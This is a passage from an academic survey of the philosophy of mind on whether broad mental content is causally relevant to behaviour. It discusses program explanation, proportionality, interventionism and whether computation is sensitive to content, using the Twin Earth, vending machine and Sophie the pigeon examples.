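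This does give the environment a part in programming the movement, without describing the movement as an attempt to get water, which would raise separate questions. But it gives no role to the difference between H2O and XYZ. If Twin Oscar's glass slides ten centimetres, his hand will follow it too. It also doesn't help with beliefs about things that are not currently affecting the believer. Oscar may pack a swimming costume because he believes that Finland has many lakes, but no light from the lakes guides his hands while he packs.

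### Whether programming is causal

Even when a property clearly programs for an effect, one can doubt whether that makes it *causally* relevant. Jaegwon Kim complained that a programming property has only informational relevance, because it indicates that a cause is present but is not itself a cause. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for functionalists*, makes a similar complaint, although she likes much of the account. She quotes an example from the 1988 paper in which someone's coughing explains why a conductor is annoyed. Fred's cough annoyed the conductor, but as Jackson and Pettit put it, "it did not have to be Fred", since Mary's or Harry's cough would have done so too.

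Beebee agrees that "someone coughed" is a good explanation, and thinks that functional mental properties explain behaviour in the same way. She objects to calling such properties causally relevant, as Jackson and Pettit began to do in 1990. In her view, that gives functional properties a distinctively causal role, which they do not have. She points out that their 1990 paper describes a merely relevant property as "perfectly inert", and that Jackson wrote in 2012 that "functional properties do not do any causing".

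Part of this dispute is about what "causal relevance" means. *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, by Cynthia and Graham Macdonald, reads the phrase in the recent literature, including the 1988 paper, as short for *causal-explanatory* relevance. If it means only that, a property can be causally relevant without causing anything. According to PhilArchive's overview of the subject, Pierre Jacob took a similar position in 1992, arguing that broad content is compatible with causal relevance even if not with efficacy. Demeter's *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences* (2002) argues that philosophers on both sides have conflated program explanation with Kim's model. In Kim's model, a higher-level property takes part in causation by depending on a physical property that does. Demeter holds that the two models rest on different accounts of how higher-level properties depend on lower-level ones.

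Beebee herself shows that an inert property can explain a great deal. She borrows David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. If someone grimaces and says "ouch", learning that he is in pain is informative, because he might have been acting in a play, looking for sympathy, or responding to a threat. Such information can also help us change behaviour. Sally is getting ready too slowly because she thinks her train leaves in half an hour, when it leaves in twenty minutes. We don't know how to adjust the relevant neurons directly, but we can correct her belief by showing her the timetable. Jackson and Pettit could accept all this and give up the word "causal" without losing much.

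Lewis's view also gives the environmental part of content an explanatory role, though not that of programming. If we learn that Oscar's belief is about H2O and not XYZ, we learn part of the causal history of his reaching for the glass: which liquid he dealt with when he acquired the concept. Learning that a disc came from the mint likewise tells us part of the causal history of the vending machine's accepting it. If giving information about causal history is enough, both explanations succeed, and the vending machine no longer illustrates a problem. Anyone who thinks the coin's origin is irrelevant in some important way will want a stricter standard.

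### Whether too many properties qualify

Beebee's main argument against counting functional properties as causally relevant is that doing so counts the same cause twice. Suppose someone takes a sleeping pill and falls asleep. The chemical in the pill is causally relevant. If we add that the pill's being *soporific*, or apt to cause sleep, is relevant too, we seem to have named the same cause again by its effect. We could do this for anything. The pillowcases on Beebee's washing line are disposed to move exactly as they are moving now when they hang there in exactly this wind, but that disposition doesn't help to move them.

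She also invents the property of being a *letter-maker*. Something is a letter-maker if it is in a state that typically causes a letter to appear on her screen and that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause. Her cat Fang is a letter-maker while standing on the "k" key. It would be strange to say that a "k" appeared partly because Fang was a letter-maker.

Pettit now says that he and Jackson used dispositions such as fragility only to illustrate how programming need not add to our causal understanding, and that it is "utterly implausible" that dispositions are causes. He thinks functional states are different because each has to meet several conditions. Even if one condition is a connection with the effect we want to explain, the others may tell us something new. If Oscar's belief about the glass also leads him to warn a friend not to knock it over, citing the belief tells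 us more than that he was in a state apt to make him reach. Beebee replies that this does not rule out all the unwanted cases. The invitation to a seminar speaker was a potential cause of the seminar, and the connection was not inevitable, since the speaker's train might have been cancelled. Yet being a potential cause of the seminar is not a further property of the invitation that helped to bring the seminar about.

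The program account deals better with another of her cases. Jagbir smiles at Jake, and Jake smiles back. Jagbir therefore has the property of smiling-or-climbing-Everest, and since she was most unlikely to climb Everest, Jake would not have smiled if she had lacked it. The property passes a simple counterfactual test for relevance. We can exclude it by requiring that every way of having a programming property would bring about the effect. Coughing by someone or other meets this requirement, since anybody's cough would have annoyed the conductor, but smiling-or-climbing-Everest does not, since Jake would not have smiled if Jagbir had climbed Everest instead.

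That requirement removes properties that are too general, but not properties that are too specific. If F ensures that an efficacious property is present, so does F together with anything else one cares to add:

$$\text{if } F \Rightarrow G, \text{ then } (F \text{ and } H) \Rightarrow G$$

The combined property of believing that there is water in the glass and having been born on a Tuesday programs for reaching as well as the belief alone does. Jackson and Pettit could answer that a good explanation leaves out whatever contributes nothing to the programming. This requirement is close to proportionality, which also offers a rival reason to favour higher-level causes. It rules out the day of Oscar's birth and the peg's Norwegian origin. In explaining the movement of his arm, it also rules out the fact that the liquid he grew up with was H2O.

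## Difference-making and proportionality

If Oscar had not believed there was water in the glass, he would not have reached for it. Some philosophers think this kind of dependence is enough for causation. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, uses this principle to argue that mental causes have physical effects, while granting that it also yields other high-level causes that may look problematic. But the dispute about broad content concerns properties, and irrelevant properties easily pass this test. For example, when a fire's heat melts wax, the fire's smoke passes the test even though it doesn't melt the wax.

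Beakley (2002), in *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?*, gives a similar case with numbers. The chance of rain on any given day is 10%, but 75% on a day when the atmospheric pressure drops. A working barometer falls whenever the pressure does, so the chance of rain is also 75% on a day when the barometer falls. Hans Reichenbach and Wesley Salmon proposed a rule that excludes the barometer. In their probabilistic sense, X screens off Y from Z if

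$$P(Z \mid X \text{ and } Y) = P(Z \mid X) \neq P(Z \mid Y)$$

Rain is as likely as before if somebody holds the needle up while the pressure drops, but much less likely if somebody pushes the needle down while the pressure is steady. To apply the rule, though, we need days on which the needle doesn't match the pressure. Nobody on Earth has Oscar's brain state together with Twin Oscar's history, so we can't learn which of the two matters by observing people on Earth.

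By the simple counterfactual test, even a coin's value affects the sound it makes when it hits the floor, because a coin of a different value would most likely have been a slightly different size. Rubenstein credits Verónica Gómez Sánchez with this objection to counterfactual tests in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*. Content may likewise pass the test without affecting behaviour. If Oscar had not believed there was water in the glass, his brain would most likely have been in a different state, and that alone could explain why he would not have reached for it.

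### Interventions and contrasts

James Woodward's account of causation deals with smoke by asking what would happen if we changed the smoke and nothing else. An intervention on X with respect to Y changes X in such a way that any change in Y comes about only through the change in X. X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. Filtering out the smoke while leaving the flame alone is an intervention on the smoke, and the wax still melts. Putting out the fire also removes the smoke, but it is not an intervention on the smoke, because it affects the wax by removing the heat. (Michael Rescorla has used interventions to argue that content is causally relevant too.)

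We still have to decide what to change X *to*. Suppose someone cuts a cord at a particular point, and the weight hanging from it falls. The weight would still have fallen if the cut had been a centimetre higher, but not if there had been no cut. Šuster (2001), in *Semifactuals and Epiphenomenalism*, takes this puzzle from Donald Nute and argues that to test whether a property matters, we should remove it completely instead of replacing it with one that is barely different. He uses this against LePore and Loewer, who argued that Gus would still have flipped the switch if his decision had been physically somewhat different. Šuster replies that this doesn't show that the decision's physical properties fail the test, because other physical properties have replaced them.

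Contrasts also matter for the vending machine. Whether being a genuine quarter makes a difference depends on what we compare it with.

| What replaces the genuine quarter | What changes | Does the machine still accept? | Does it make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coin | shape and origin | no | yes |
| a button | shape and origin | no | yes |
| a quarter flattened by a train | shape only | no | yes |
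| a perfect counterfeit | origin only | yes | no |

So "the machine accepted it because it was a genuine quarter" is true if the alternative is a button, but misleading if the alternative is a counterfeit. Similarly, Oscar's belief that there is water in the glass makes a difference to whether he reaches when the alternative is believing the glass is empty, but not when the alternative is Twin Oscar's belief about XYZ. People usually have contrasts like the one with the empty glass in mind when they explain behaviour, which is why such explanations seem obviously correct. But in each of those contrasts, Oscar's brain differs too.

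Šuster's advice does not answer the charge against content here. If content depends on history, Swampman's states have no content, yet he still reaches for the glass. Šuster himself concludes that the charge against mental properties stands, though he also doubts that the counterfactual test is much use for mental events in general.

### The pigeon and the red patch

In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed a principle about how much detail a cause should contain. His example is a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at anything red and nothing else. She sees a scarlet patch and pecks. The patch's being red seems a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, since she would also have pecked at crimson. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, states the principle in terms of screening off, in the counterfactual sense in which a coin's shape screens off its origin.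 A cause c of an effect e must meet two conditions:

- *Required*: none of c's parts screens c off from e.
- *Enough*: c screens off from e everything that c is a part of.

"Part" has an unusual meaning here. Socrates' drinking the hemlock is a part of his *guzzling* it, because guzzling is drinking plus something more. The drinking occurs in every possible situation where the guzzling does, and in some others. Likewise, being red is a part of being scarlet, and being coloured is a part of being red.

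| Candidate cause | Required? | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet | no: she would have pecked at a red patch that wasn't scarlet | yes |
| red | yes: she would not have pecked at a coloured patch that wasn't red | yes: she would have pecked at a red patch that wasn't scarlet |
| coloured | yes | no: she would not have pecked at a coloured patch that wasn't red |

Only red meets both conditions. For a pigeon that had learned to peck only at scarlet, red would be too general, and scarlet would be proportional instead.

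Yablo first used the principle against the exclusion problem, which he calls the threat from below. If a headache makes him wince, he would also have winced if the same headache had occurred through a different brain state. The headache therefore screens off the brain state, as red screens off scarlet. Critics have replied that brain states are not related to mental states as shades are to colours. For example, nothing can be scarlet and bordeaux in the same place at once, but one person might be in two brain states that each suffice for the same mental state. Harbecke (2013), in *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism*, answers that Yablo needs only a looser relation, in which for the brain event to occur is for the mental event to occur in a certain way. But Oscar's brain state doesn't stand even in this relation to his belief about water, because Twin Oscar has the same brain state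 but not the belief. So even if Yablo's answer to the exclusion problem works, broad content needs a separate answer.

### The threat from within

Proportionality seems to count against broad content. Suppose Yablo wants water and holds out his hand. His duplicate on Twin Earth, who wants XYZ, would have done the same in his place. Yablo could say that the duplicate does something different, namely reaching for XYZ, but he prefers not to rely on that, because both also simply reach out, and he wants his desire to be a cause of that too. But he would have reached out even without a desire for water, if his internal state had been the same. The desire for water therefore appears to contain unnecessary detail about his surroundings, just as being scarlet contains unnecessary detail about the shade. The real cause seems to be an internal surrogate, such as a syntactic state, a state with narrow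 content or a brain state. Yablo calls this problem the threat from within.

He replies that the principle disqualifies a cause only if one of the cause's own *parts* screens it off. He distinguishes *thick* attitudes from *thin* ones. A thick belief or desire has enough internal detail that removing its relations to the outside world leaves a surrogate. That surrogate is part of the attitude, so a thick attitude may well violate proportionality. A thin attitude has too little internal detail to leave a surrogate. For example, Oscar, Helen Keller and an expert chemist may all want water while thinking of it in very different ways. If "wanting water" means only what they have in common, removing the relation to water leaves no particular internal state. The surrogate in Oscar's head is then not part of his desire, so the principle doesn't apply.

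Yablo argues that disqualifying thin attitudes as well would require a much stronger principle, which he calls *superproportionality*. It holds that c causes e only if no other candidate cause screens c off from e, and c screens off every other candidate. Bertrand Russell's argument against the notion of a cause shows that, under this principle, nothing that happens before an effect can cause it. Something always happens between the earlier event and the effect and screens the earlier event off, as a burning fuse screens off the match.

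### How often rival causes eliminate one another

Yablo adds a calculation. Suppose there are n candidate causes of e, all occurring together. For each pair, we ask whether e would have occurred if one candidate had occurred without the other, and the same question the other way round. Yablo supposes that yes and no are equally likely each time. To survive a particular rival, a candidate must screen it off and must not be screened off in return, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Its chance of surviving all n − 1 rivals is (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹, so the probability that every candidate fails is

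$$\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n-1}\right)^n$$

For two candidates this is (3/4)² = 0.5625, or 56%. For three it is (15/16)³, or 82%.

The formula treats each candidate's fate at the hands of one rival as independent of its fate at the hands of another. It also treats one candidate's elimination as independent of another's, and Yablo admits in a note that this is not strictly true. If a candidate survives, it must have eliminated all its rivals, so there can never be two survivors. Without this second assumption, the probability that somebody survives is therefore just the sum of the individual chances, and the probability that nobody does is

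$$1 - n\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n-1}$$

| Candidates | Yablo's formula | Allowing for the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 81% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% |

The correction is small, and changing the even odds wouldn't help superproportionality either. If the probability of screening off is p, the chance of surviving one rival is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Real candidate causes are not random, so the percentages shouldn't be taken literally, but the calculation makes it plausible that superproportionality would leave many effects without a cause.

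This does not show that the threat from within depends on superproportionality. A critic could say that c is not a cause if some rival occurring at the same time screens c off but c does not screen off the rival. Under this rule, two rivals can never eliminate each other. Three rivals can all be eliminated only if each eliminates the next in a circle, which has a probability of 2 × (1/4)³, or about 3%, on Yablo's even odds. The rule also gives the right answer for the vending machine, where it eliminates origin but not shape.

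Whether the rule eliminates Oscar's belief that there is water in the glass depends on which rival we compare it with. If the rival is the particular brain state he is in, the rule eliminates neither, because each screens off the other. Oscar would still have reached for the glass if he had been in that brain state without the belief, as Twin Oscar is, or if he had had the belief through a slightly different brain state. This is a good result for Yablo. But if the rival is N, the more general property of having *some* brain state that would move a thirsty person's arm towards the glass, the rule eliminates the belief. Oscar would still have reached if he had had N without a belief about water, but not if he had had the belief without N.

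A further difficulty arises whether or not everyone who believes there is water in the glass has N. If they all do, N is part of the belief in Yablo's sense, because it occurs in every possible situation in which the belief does. The belief is then not thin, and ordinary proportionality rules it out. If some people have the belief without N, the belief may not be enough for reaching. For example, Oedipus's desire to marry a certain woman is too thin to explain why he courts her if we leave out how he thinks of her.

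### What the cat wanted

Yablo's best defence is to deny that a property like N is a serious candidate. He borrows an example from W. V. Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof. The cat could have had this desire through many different physiological states. According to Quine, these states are so miscellaneous that no manageable anatomical description would cover them, even if we knew all about cats. Their common feature is their relation to the roof.

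Yablo gives the example of becoming anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. No list of internal beliefs, such as the belief that he is in a place with wine, baguettes and unfiltered cigarettes, can replace this belief, because he could come to think of himself as being in Paris in too many other ways for the list to be complete. Tomorrow he might learn that some unfamiliar street is in Paris, and from then on finding himself there would make him anxious. We can predict this if we know that he is anxious about Paris, but not if we have only today's list of internal states.

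Whether the city unifies these states depends partly on how his mind works. Perhaps every sign of Paris leads to a single internal state, as every thought about water would involve Fodor's symbol WATER, and that state makes him anxious. If so, there is a simple internal cause, and only the ways of producing it vary. If instead many separate states each make him anxious, that would be a remarkable coincidence unless they had something to do with Paris. But then Paris explains how they all came to make him anxious, which is the role Dretske gave to content.

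*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes Yablo's later suggestion that we should trade proportionality off against *naturalness*, the degree to which a property marks a real similarity between things. Beliefs about Paris and internal states both include unnecessary detail, about the surroundings and the brain respectively, but removing it would leave less natural properties, so both may count as causes.

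Gómez Sánchez gives a case against relying on naturalness in this way. Imagine a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and at yellow things. "Red or yellow" seems to lump two causes together. Now suppose physicists discover that all red or yellow things, and no others, reflect a special kind of photon, which the pigeon's eye does not distinguish from other photons. Being red or yellow would then be quite a natural property, but we would have learned nothing new about why the pigeon pecked. Similarly, a relation to the roof may be a natural way to group the cat's brain states even if the cat's muscles do not respond to that relation.

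Quine's example thus supports describing internal states by their relations to outside things, because we may have no better way to pick them out. It offers less support for the view that differences between duplicates matter. Yablo's duplicate becomes anxious about the corresponding city on Twin Earth, and that city unifies the duplicate's internal states just as well. (Yablo also considers cases in which the effect depends on whether an internal state matches or tracks the environment, such as winning a quiz or catching a ball, but these concern success rather than mere movement.)

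### Difference-making in nearby circumstances

Christian List and Peter Menzies arrived at a version of proportionality from a different direction. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, explains their view and criticises it. They hold that F causes G if and only if F makes a difference to G, which means that both of these conditionals are true:

- If F were present, G would be present.
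- If F were absent, G would be absent.

When F and G are both actually present, many philosophers count the conditional about presence as automatically true. List and Menzies instead require G to be present in *all* the circumstances with F that are most similar to the actual ones, and there can be several. This gives the same results for Sophie as Yablo's principle. The patch's being scarlet fails the test, because if the patch had not been scarlet, it might have been crimson. List and Menzies conclude that a high-level cause can exclude the lower-level state that realises it, which is the reverse of the usual exclusion problem.

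Their account seems to favour broad content. We can ignore Twin Earth because it is very unlike Oscar's actual circumstances. In all circumstances similar to his own, Oscar reaches for the glass if he believes there is water in it, and doesn't reach if he lacks that belief. But by the same test, a coin's origin also counts as a difference-maker wherever good counterfeits are rare. If half the quarters in a town were perfect counterfeits, origin would no longer count, because a disc that had not come from the mint might well have been one of them. The vending machine could be exactly the same in both places and respond to the same features. The difference is in how reliably a coin's origin goes with its shape.

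*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* calls the general difficulty *piggybacking*. Black holes exist in all circumstances even slightly similar to ours. So "the presentation of a red patch, together with the existence of black holes" meets both of List and Menzies's conditions for causing Sophie to peck, although black holes are irrelevant to her pecking. Meeting these conditions therefore doesn't show that every ingredient of broad content is relevant.

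McDonnell objects that the conditions also exclude too much. We ordinarily say that Socrates died because he drank hemlock, that a rock broke the window, and that the dog's bark woke the baby. But another poison would also have killed Socrates, a cricket ball would have broken the window, and a slammed door would have woken the baby. If causes must be proportional, all three claims are false. In another case, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, but if she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. The window would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw doesn't satisfy the conditional about absence, although everyone agrees that it broke the window. Woodward's original account counts her throw as a cause because it holds fixed that Billy did not throw. McDonnell argues that List and Menzies cannot rely on the credibility of Woodward's theory, because theirs departs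 from it.

McDonnell concludes that proportionality is a virtue of causal *explanations*, which other considerations can outweigh, and not a condition on causation. Rubenstein, in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, calls this an epistemic reading and distinguishes it from metaphysical and pragmatic ones. On a metaphysical reading, a disproportionate causal claim is false, while on a pragmatic reading it is merely misleading to assert. On an epistemic reading, proportionality can't settle whether beliefs cause anything. It still bears on the dispute about broad content, which is about what belongs in a correct causal explanation.

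The hemlock example supports broad content less than it may seem to. "He died because he drank hemlock" is an acceptable ordinary causal claim although another poison would have done, and so is "Oscar reached because he had a belief about water", although a belief about XYZ would have done. But hemlock's particular chemistry is how this poison killed Socrates, whereas the fact that Oscar grew up with H2O and not XYZ is no part of how his brain moved his arm. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* makes a relevant distinction. Snapping suddenly is a specific way for a bolt to snap, but falling into the water and being unable to swim does not seem to be a specific way of falling into the water. If Oscar's belief consists of an internal state plus a history, the history is a further fact and doesn't specify the internal state more closely. McDonnell gives us a reason to tolerate unnecessary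 precision about a cause, but not to count an accompanying fact as relevant.

### Woodward's weaker version

In *Proportionality*, a short essay about his book *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward says that a good causal claim avoids two faults. *Falsity* is claiming that the effect depends on something when it doesn't, as in the claim that Sophie pecked because the patch was some colour or other. *Omission* is leaving out a dependence that the claim should represent. Saying that she pecked because the patch was scarlet omits the fact that she would have pecked at other reds. Omission comes in degrees, so a true claim can be more or less proportional, and Woodward never made proportionality a condition on causation.

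By this standard, "Oscar reached because he believed there was water in the glass" is true and omits only that a belief about XYZ would have had the same effect. This omission hardly matters for most purposes on Earth. Woodward's version is therefore more favourable to broad content than Yablo's, but a description of the internal state that Oscar and Twin Oscar share would omit less.

Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, points out that very specific causes can satisfy Woodward's condition too. Suppose a picture weighing 32 pounds falls because its hook can support only 20. We can cite its exact weight, even though it may seem that we should cite only its weighing more than 20 pounds. To do so, we say that its weight W = 32 and that F = g(W), where F is 1 if the picture falls and 0 if it doesn't, and g gives 1 for any weight over 20 pounds and 0 otherwise. This explanation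 is true and leaves nothing out, because g shows that the exact weight matters only in being over 20 pounds.

The same can be done for Oscar. Let R be whether he reaches, B his brain state and E the surroundings and history that help to give his belief its content. If we write

$$R = g(B, E)$$

and add that g takes the same value whatever E is, we have mentioned everything on which his content depends and committed no falsity or omission. Evidently, including a variable in a perfectly good explanation does not show that it makes a difference.

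In a reply, Woodward accepted Hitchcock's point but added that proportionality is also a guide to when an explanation has enough detail. To explain the pressure of a thin gas, we can cite its temperature and volume, and facts about the positions of its molecules would add nothing. To explain the movement of Oscar's arm, we need to know only that he has a brain state of the right general type, not which neurons are firing or what filled the lakes where he grew up. Here proportionality supports high-level internal states over detailed neural ones, but gives no special support to broad content.

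Another of Hitchcock's suggestions may help broad content more. He prefers W to a variable that records only whether the picture weighs more than 20 pounds, because W can also be used to work out the postage and whether he can lift the picture. Perhaps a belief about water is worth citing for a similar reason. It helps to explain why Oscar reaches, what he tells his friends, where he looks when the glass is empty and whether he turns out to be right. Some of these effects depend on his surroundings, so a single broad description may serve better than a different internal one for each effect. This argument rests on convenience and breadth, though, and doesn't show that content has any extra influence over his arm.

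### Letting the effect choose the categories

Researchers in machine learning have developed a procedure that resembles Yablo's principle. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona call it *causal feature learning*. One of its motivating tasks is to work out which feature of a digital image, such as a red traffic light, makes a self-driving car stop, when the data consist only of pixel values. The procedure groups together all the detailed states that would have the same effect if we brought them about. If do(x) means intervening to produce state x, then two states belong to the same group exactly when

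$$P(Y = y \mid do(x_1)) = P(Y = y \mid do(x_2)) \quad \text{for every value } y \text{ of the effect } Y$$

Applied to Sophie, this divides the whole range of hues into red and everything else.

*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* generalises both this procedure and Yablo's principle. It requires causes to have *determinate* effects, meaning that the probability of the effect is the same however one brings the cause about. "Not scarlet" does not have a determinate effect on Sophie, because a crimson patch would make her peck and a green one wouldn't. On this account, the preferred variable is the coarsest one whose values all have determinate effects.

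Suppose, with invented numbers, that three patterns of brain activity are possible in a thirsty person looking at a glass.

| Brain pattern | Belief on Earth | Belief on Twin Earth | Chance of reaching on either planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | there is water in it | there is XYZ in it | 95% |
| B | there is water in it | there is XYZ in it | 95% |
| C | it is empty | it is empty | 5% |

The procedure puts A and B in one group and C in another, so it favours a state more general than any particular brain pattern. But it also puts people on Earth in the same groups as their duplicates on Twin Earth. A variable that records only whether someone believes there is water in the glass does not even have determinate effects, since those who don't believe it include Twin Oscar, who will probably reach, and people in state C, who probably won't. (If the effect were drinking H2O, the procedure would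 keep the planets apart.)

According to a theorem in the same paper, if a variable with determinate effects makes a difference to Y, so does every *refinement* of it, meaning a variable whose values are more specific versions of the original ones. Each refined value has the same effect as the value it refines, so if the original values differed in their effects, the refined ones do too. This might seem to restore broad content. The paper favours coarse variables because claims about them are more informative. The claim that red as opposed to not red makes Sophie peck implies the same claim about scarlet as opposed to cyan, but the claim about scarlet and cyan does not imply the one about red.

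Believing that there is water in the glass, as opposed to believing on Earth that it is empty, refines the grouping in the table, so it counts as a cause of reaching. But by the same theorem, being a well-shaped disc *from the mint*, as opposed to a flattened disc from the mint, counts as a cause of the vending machine's accepting the coin. Adding the same condition to both sides of a good contrast always gives another contrast that counts as a cause.

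In the paper, proportionality is also relative to a chosen range of possibilities. If we leave out Twin Earth, the remaining cases are all on Earth, and the coarsest grouping puts A and B on one side and C on the other. This grouping exactly separates people who believe there is water in the glass from people who believe it is empty. Broad content is then perfectly proportional to reaching, but so is the internal state that always accompanies it. To find out which of them makes the difference, we have to include situations in which the same internal state has a different content.

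## Whether computations can be sensitive to content

Stich, Fodor and Egan disagree about much else, but all three accept that a computing system responds to the form of its internal states and not to what those states represent. Michael Rescorla thinks this view is a dogma, and Carrie Figdor thinks it depends on an unsupported assumption about brains. Jens Harbecke and Oron Shagrir accept the view but deny that it makes content irrelevant.

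### The insensitivity argument

Ned Block described the problem in 1990 as a paradox about how the content of thoughts could have effects. Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, turns the paradox into an argument. With the link to behaviour spelled out, it runs:

1. Computational processes are sensitive to the syntax of internal states, not to their content.
2. Computational processes produce behaviour.
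3. A property of an internal state is causally relevant to behaviour only if the processes that produce the behaviour are sensitive to that property.
4. So the content of an internal state is causally irrelevant to behaviour.

The argument does not mention the environment, and Figdor points out that it would count against narrow content as much as broad. It counts specifically against broad content only if one adds a premise close to Local Causation, that internal processes can respond only to properties that don't depend on anything outside the system.

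It isn't obvious what "sensitive" means. Rescorla's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists other ways of putting the premise, such as that computation has "access" only to syntax, and notes that they may not all be equivalent. Shagrir gives the example of a pocket calculator on which the digits 0 and 1 stand for zero and one. If everyone agreed that from now on the digits stood for an apple and an orange, the keys would still produce the same displays. This suggests that a process is sensitive to a property if changing only that property would sometimes change what the process does.

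The encyclopedia compares content, on this view, to the shadow of a moving car. The shadow follows a regular path along the road, but its position now has no influence on its position a second later. Similarly, thoughts might follow one another in an order that makes sense given their contents, without those contents affecting which thought comes next. The worry extends beyond theories on which the brain manipulates symbols, since most connectionists also accept that computation is insensitive to content.

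### Changing what someone wants

Rescorla (2012) rejects the first premise in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*. In *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he explains that the premise is so close to the conclusion that anyone who accepts it can hardly avoid the conclusion.

Rescorla's argument depends on where a state's content comes from. A calculator's content is *derived*, because its users decide what its digits stand for. A person's thoughts have *original* content, which depends partly on how the thoughts work together and on the person's dealings with the world, not on an observer's interpretation. He then considers intervening on each kind of content. We can change a calculator's content just by reinterpreting it, and the calculation goes on as before. But suppose a man wants water and is walking to the sink. We can't make him want orange juice by reinterpreting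 him. We have to change something in him, and then he will go to the refrigerator instead. By Woodward's interventionist test, then, what the man wants is relevant to where he walks, and at least some computations are sensitive to content.

Rescorla also has a scientific example. According to one successful model of vision, the visual system starts from the assumption that objects probably move slowly. In a simple version of such a model, the eye's measurement of an object's speed is m, with variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the prior assumption is a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\sigma_p^2$. The system's estimate of the speed is then

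$$\hat{v} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2}\, m$$

If the two variances are equal, an object measured at 10 centimetres a second seems to move at 5. If we triple the variance of the prior, so that the system assigns a higher probability to fast movement, the same object seems to move at 7.5. Rescorla reports that manipulating this prior does make things look faster. The model explains the change in terms of the probability that the visual system assigns to a hypothesis about speed, without specifying how neurons carry out the calculation.

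An obvious objection is that these manipulations change more than content. Changing a desire for water into a desire for orange juice presumably also replaces one inner symbol with another. If the symbol causes the behaviour, the manipulation intervenes on the symbol and changes the content only as a side effect, just as putting out a fire also gets rid of its smoke.

Rescorla denies that content must be carried by a separate symbol with its own syntax. The definition of a Turing machine requires symbols but does not specify what makes two marks the same symbol. We usually sort marks by shape, but we could also sort them by what they represent. A machine table could then have an entry for a symbol whose identity depends partly on its representing water. Rescorla thinks that many mental representations are of this kind, and he sees no evidence in perception or navigation of the pure syntax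 Fodor described. His encyclopedia entry also reports a related criticism of Egan. If the visual system estimates that something is 5 metres away, the number 5 depends on our choice of units, but the distance does not. The critics conclude that the content of the estimate matters to the explanation, not the number.

Even if Rescorla is right about syntax, the man's brain state still changes when his desire does, so one can raise the same objection about his brain state. An interventionist has a good reply for content that the brain state fixes. Nobody could change such content while keeping the brain the same, so it is unreasonable to demand an intervention that does. But this reply doesn't work for broad content, because Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same brain state and different contents. We can at least imagine giving Oscar a different past, so that his brain is the same but his desire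 is about XYZ instead of water, and he would still walk to the sink.

Rescorla does not regard Twin Earth as a refutation, and under his definition of relevance it need not be one. The definition requires only that *some* intervention on content would change behaviour, just as a dial can control a lamp even if part of its range makes no difference to the light. Changing the content from water to orange juice changes where the man walks, even though changing it from water to XYZ does not.

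However, being a genuine quarter passes the same test. Replacing the quarter with a button changes what the vending machine does, yet the coin's origin has no effect on the machine. Rescorla's argument gives a good reason to say that what people want affects what they do, but it does not show that the part of content that differs between duplicates has any effect.

### Symbols that have their content essentially

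Figdor accepts that a property of a symbol has effects only if internal processes are sensitive to it. She questions whether these processes must be insensitive to content, because she thinks philosophers have conflated two kinds of syntax. One kind concerns a symbol's role, such as being a noun, and the rules for combining it with others. The other kind is physical, presumably some pattern of neural activity. Fodor compared this physical kind to the shape of a key, which determines the locks it will open. On the standard account, syntactic roles can have effects because they supervene on physical structure. Content can't have effects in this way if it depends on the environment and physical structure does not. But Figdor sees no good scientific reason to assume that physical structure is independent of the environment.

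Figdor draws comparisons with chemistry and neuroscience. Some theoretical chemists, following a 1978 paper by R. G. Woolley, argue that a molecule has a definite shape only when it interacts with something else. According to quantum mechanics, identical nuclei in an isolated molecule would be indistinguishable, so they could not each have a fixed place in it. Neuroscientists classify brain areas partly by what they do. They identify V5 by its role in processing motion, for example, and another region by its response to faces. Figdor doubts that this practice is a stopgap, because brains vary in their wiring and visual areas in blind people seem to take over some auditory processing.

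Her third comparison concerns molecules that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. They have the same parts in the same internal arrangement, yet Figdor reports that one form of ketamine is an anaesthetic and its mirror image a stimulant that can cause psychic disorders. Whether two mirror-image shapes differ in handedness depends on the space around them. For example, the letters b and d can't be made to match by sliding them around on a table, but they can if we pick one up and turn it over. So, on Figdor's view, handedness depends on something outside the molecule and also affects what the molecule does.

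Figdor's modification of the computational model relies on a distinction between a *formal symbol-system* and a *formal-symbol system*. In the first, the rules for handling symbols refer only to relations within the system. In the second, the symbols themselves are formal too, meaning that each has its structure essentially but not its content. Figdor keeps the formal rules but replaces the formal symbols with *informal* ones, which have their content essentially but not their structure. Content can then have effects if an informal symbol's physical structure depends partly on the system's relations to its surroundings and the symbol's content supervenes on that structure. Processes that respond to the structure would then be responding to something that determines the content.

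Figdor claims only that the computational model is compatible with content having effects, not that content has them. Her examples do little to support the stronger claim. The names of brain areas show that scientists sometimes *classify* by external relations, but not that two identical brains would process anything differently. Mirror-image molecules do behave differently, even in the same surroundings, but Oscar and Twin Oscar have molecules of the same handedness, and their brains would respond alike to whatever reached them. If a molecule's shape depends on interactions with its surroundings, the same interactions can occur on Twin Earth.

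She anticipates the objection that nobody has shown that content supervenes on physical structure of the kind she describes. She replies that nothing guarantees in advance that syntactic roles supervene on physical structure either. That is a fair point about guarantees, but engineers build machines in which physical structure determines how a symbol behaves, and there is no comparable example of identical hardware processing a symbol differently because it refers to something else.

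### One gate, two functions

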